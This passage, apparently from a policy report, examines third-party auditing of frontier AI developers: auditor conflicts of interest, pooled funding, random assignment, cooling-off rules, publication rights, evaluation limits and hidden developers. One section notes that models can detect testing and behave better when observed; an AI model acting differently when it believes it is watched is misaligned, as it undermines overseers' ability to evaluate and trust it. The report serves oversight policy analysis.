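Scholl doubts that auditors' concern for their reputations would make up for weak penalties. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after Enron, but he argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He also doubts that customers would insist on strict AI audits. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code because they could die in a fire, but a company that buys an AI model bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe and might prefer a developer that spends its time on new features.

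Scholl's comparison is persuasive for any system in which developers choose among competing auditors, including California's current law. It is weaker against Brundage and colleagues' plan, because it calls for standard contracts that prevent developers from shopping around and an official body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Still, the rating agencies had government certification too, which is a reason not to rely on accreditation alone.

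Random assignment would address the problem more directly, since a developer could not punish an honest auditor by choosing another. In the model, the chance of losing the client falls to zero, and even a small, late penalty is enough to make honesty worthwhile. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. This is a real drawback, but the results from Gujarat suggest that random assignment may be worthwhile despite it. A regulator could also fund research on better tests separately, so that auditors would have a reason to improve without competing for clients.

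### Ways to make auditors more independent

**Pooled funding** would keep an auditor's income from depending on any one client. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that invest between $19 billion and $100 billion. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million per year, so the largest developers could afford more.

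A nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The companies would contribute voluntarily, at least at first, so they could threaten to stop if the fund's assessors became too critical. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

**Assignment by a third party** works well with pooled funding, because a developer that does not pay the auditor has a weaker claim to choose one. However, few auditors understand frontier models, so the state might have only a handful to choose from. The longer assignments that Duflo and colleagues suggest would make the best use of these few auditors, but Koivula and Tlaie warn that auditor and client can grow too close. They recommend changing auditors after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for companies listed on its stock exchange.

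**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, but California requires a wait only for people moving from a developer to an auditor. An auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer within the past 12 months. A 2025 draft of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply the day after they finish. A longer ban might discourage some good candidates in a field with few experts, but it seems justified because it would remove such a direct temptation.

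**A right to publish** would stop a developer from withholding an unfavorable report. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their conflicts of interest. Developers will still need to keep some details secret, such as those that would help someone steal a model. One compromise is to let evaluators say publicly if a developer has removed something important, as METR had the right to do with OpenAI in the Hugging Face inquiry.

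None of these remedies guarantees auditors access. METR already takes no fees from developers and still feels pressure to stay on good terms with them, so changing who pays auditors would not be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal duty to accept thorough evaluations would change this.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when a law requires an assessment. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from running tests only for show. Both could be right, depending on the law. Requiring only a signed report encourages companies to do the minimum, which would be harder if the auditor had a right to follow up on its findings.

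### How much evaluators can find out

Even a fully independent evaluator would have to work with immature methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that building tests that measure what they are meant to "remains notoriously difficult." Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results are often little help in predicting how a model will behave outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that testing gets less accurate as researchers move from a single model to many agents working together. The Hugging Face attack involved many agents working together.

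Models can also notice that they are being tested and behave better because of it. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. He presumably meant that the situations that matter most are becoming the hardest to recreate in a laboratory.

Evaluations can still be useful. Mallen thinks they provide fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Auditors can also answer many questions without this kind of science, by using records and interviews to check whether a company did what it promised.

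Time also limits independent evaluations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release, but it received four and had to reduce the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The public knows about the shortened review because SecureBio disclosed it under the same standard, which is a good argument for requiring such disclosures from everyone.

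METR is an example of the shortage of money and people. The Hugging Face inquiry alone took three investigators six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of donated computing. METR gets no money from AI companies or their staff, so it has to find funding elsewhere, and Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropy as unpredictable and too small for the task. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

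At the same rate, this team would need 480 days at the company and about $32 million worth of computing to study the 80 incidents in California's lawsuit. Most of the incidents were probably smaller, but this estimate covers only one developer and leaves the team no time to test new models.

Large consulting firms could supply staff much faster than independent organisations could, but they are also the most likely to sell developers other services, as Accenture does. Governments that want auditors with enough staff and no other business with the client may therefore have to pay to build up independent organisations.

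### Developers that no auditor knows about

An audit can uncover hidden work inside a known company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a developer allocates its computing power, and an auditor who compared those records with the declared training runs might find an undeclared one. Evaluators embedded at the company might also hear about a secret project in conversation with staff.

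A laboratory that trains a model on smuggled chips will not hire an independent auditor, and a regulator cannot assign one to a company it does not know about. A compulsory system could even give developers whose work is of doubtful legality a new reason to stay hidden, since registering would subject them to inspections as well as paperwork. Governments would still depend on chip records, power use, financial investigations and informants to find such developers.
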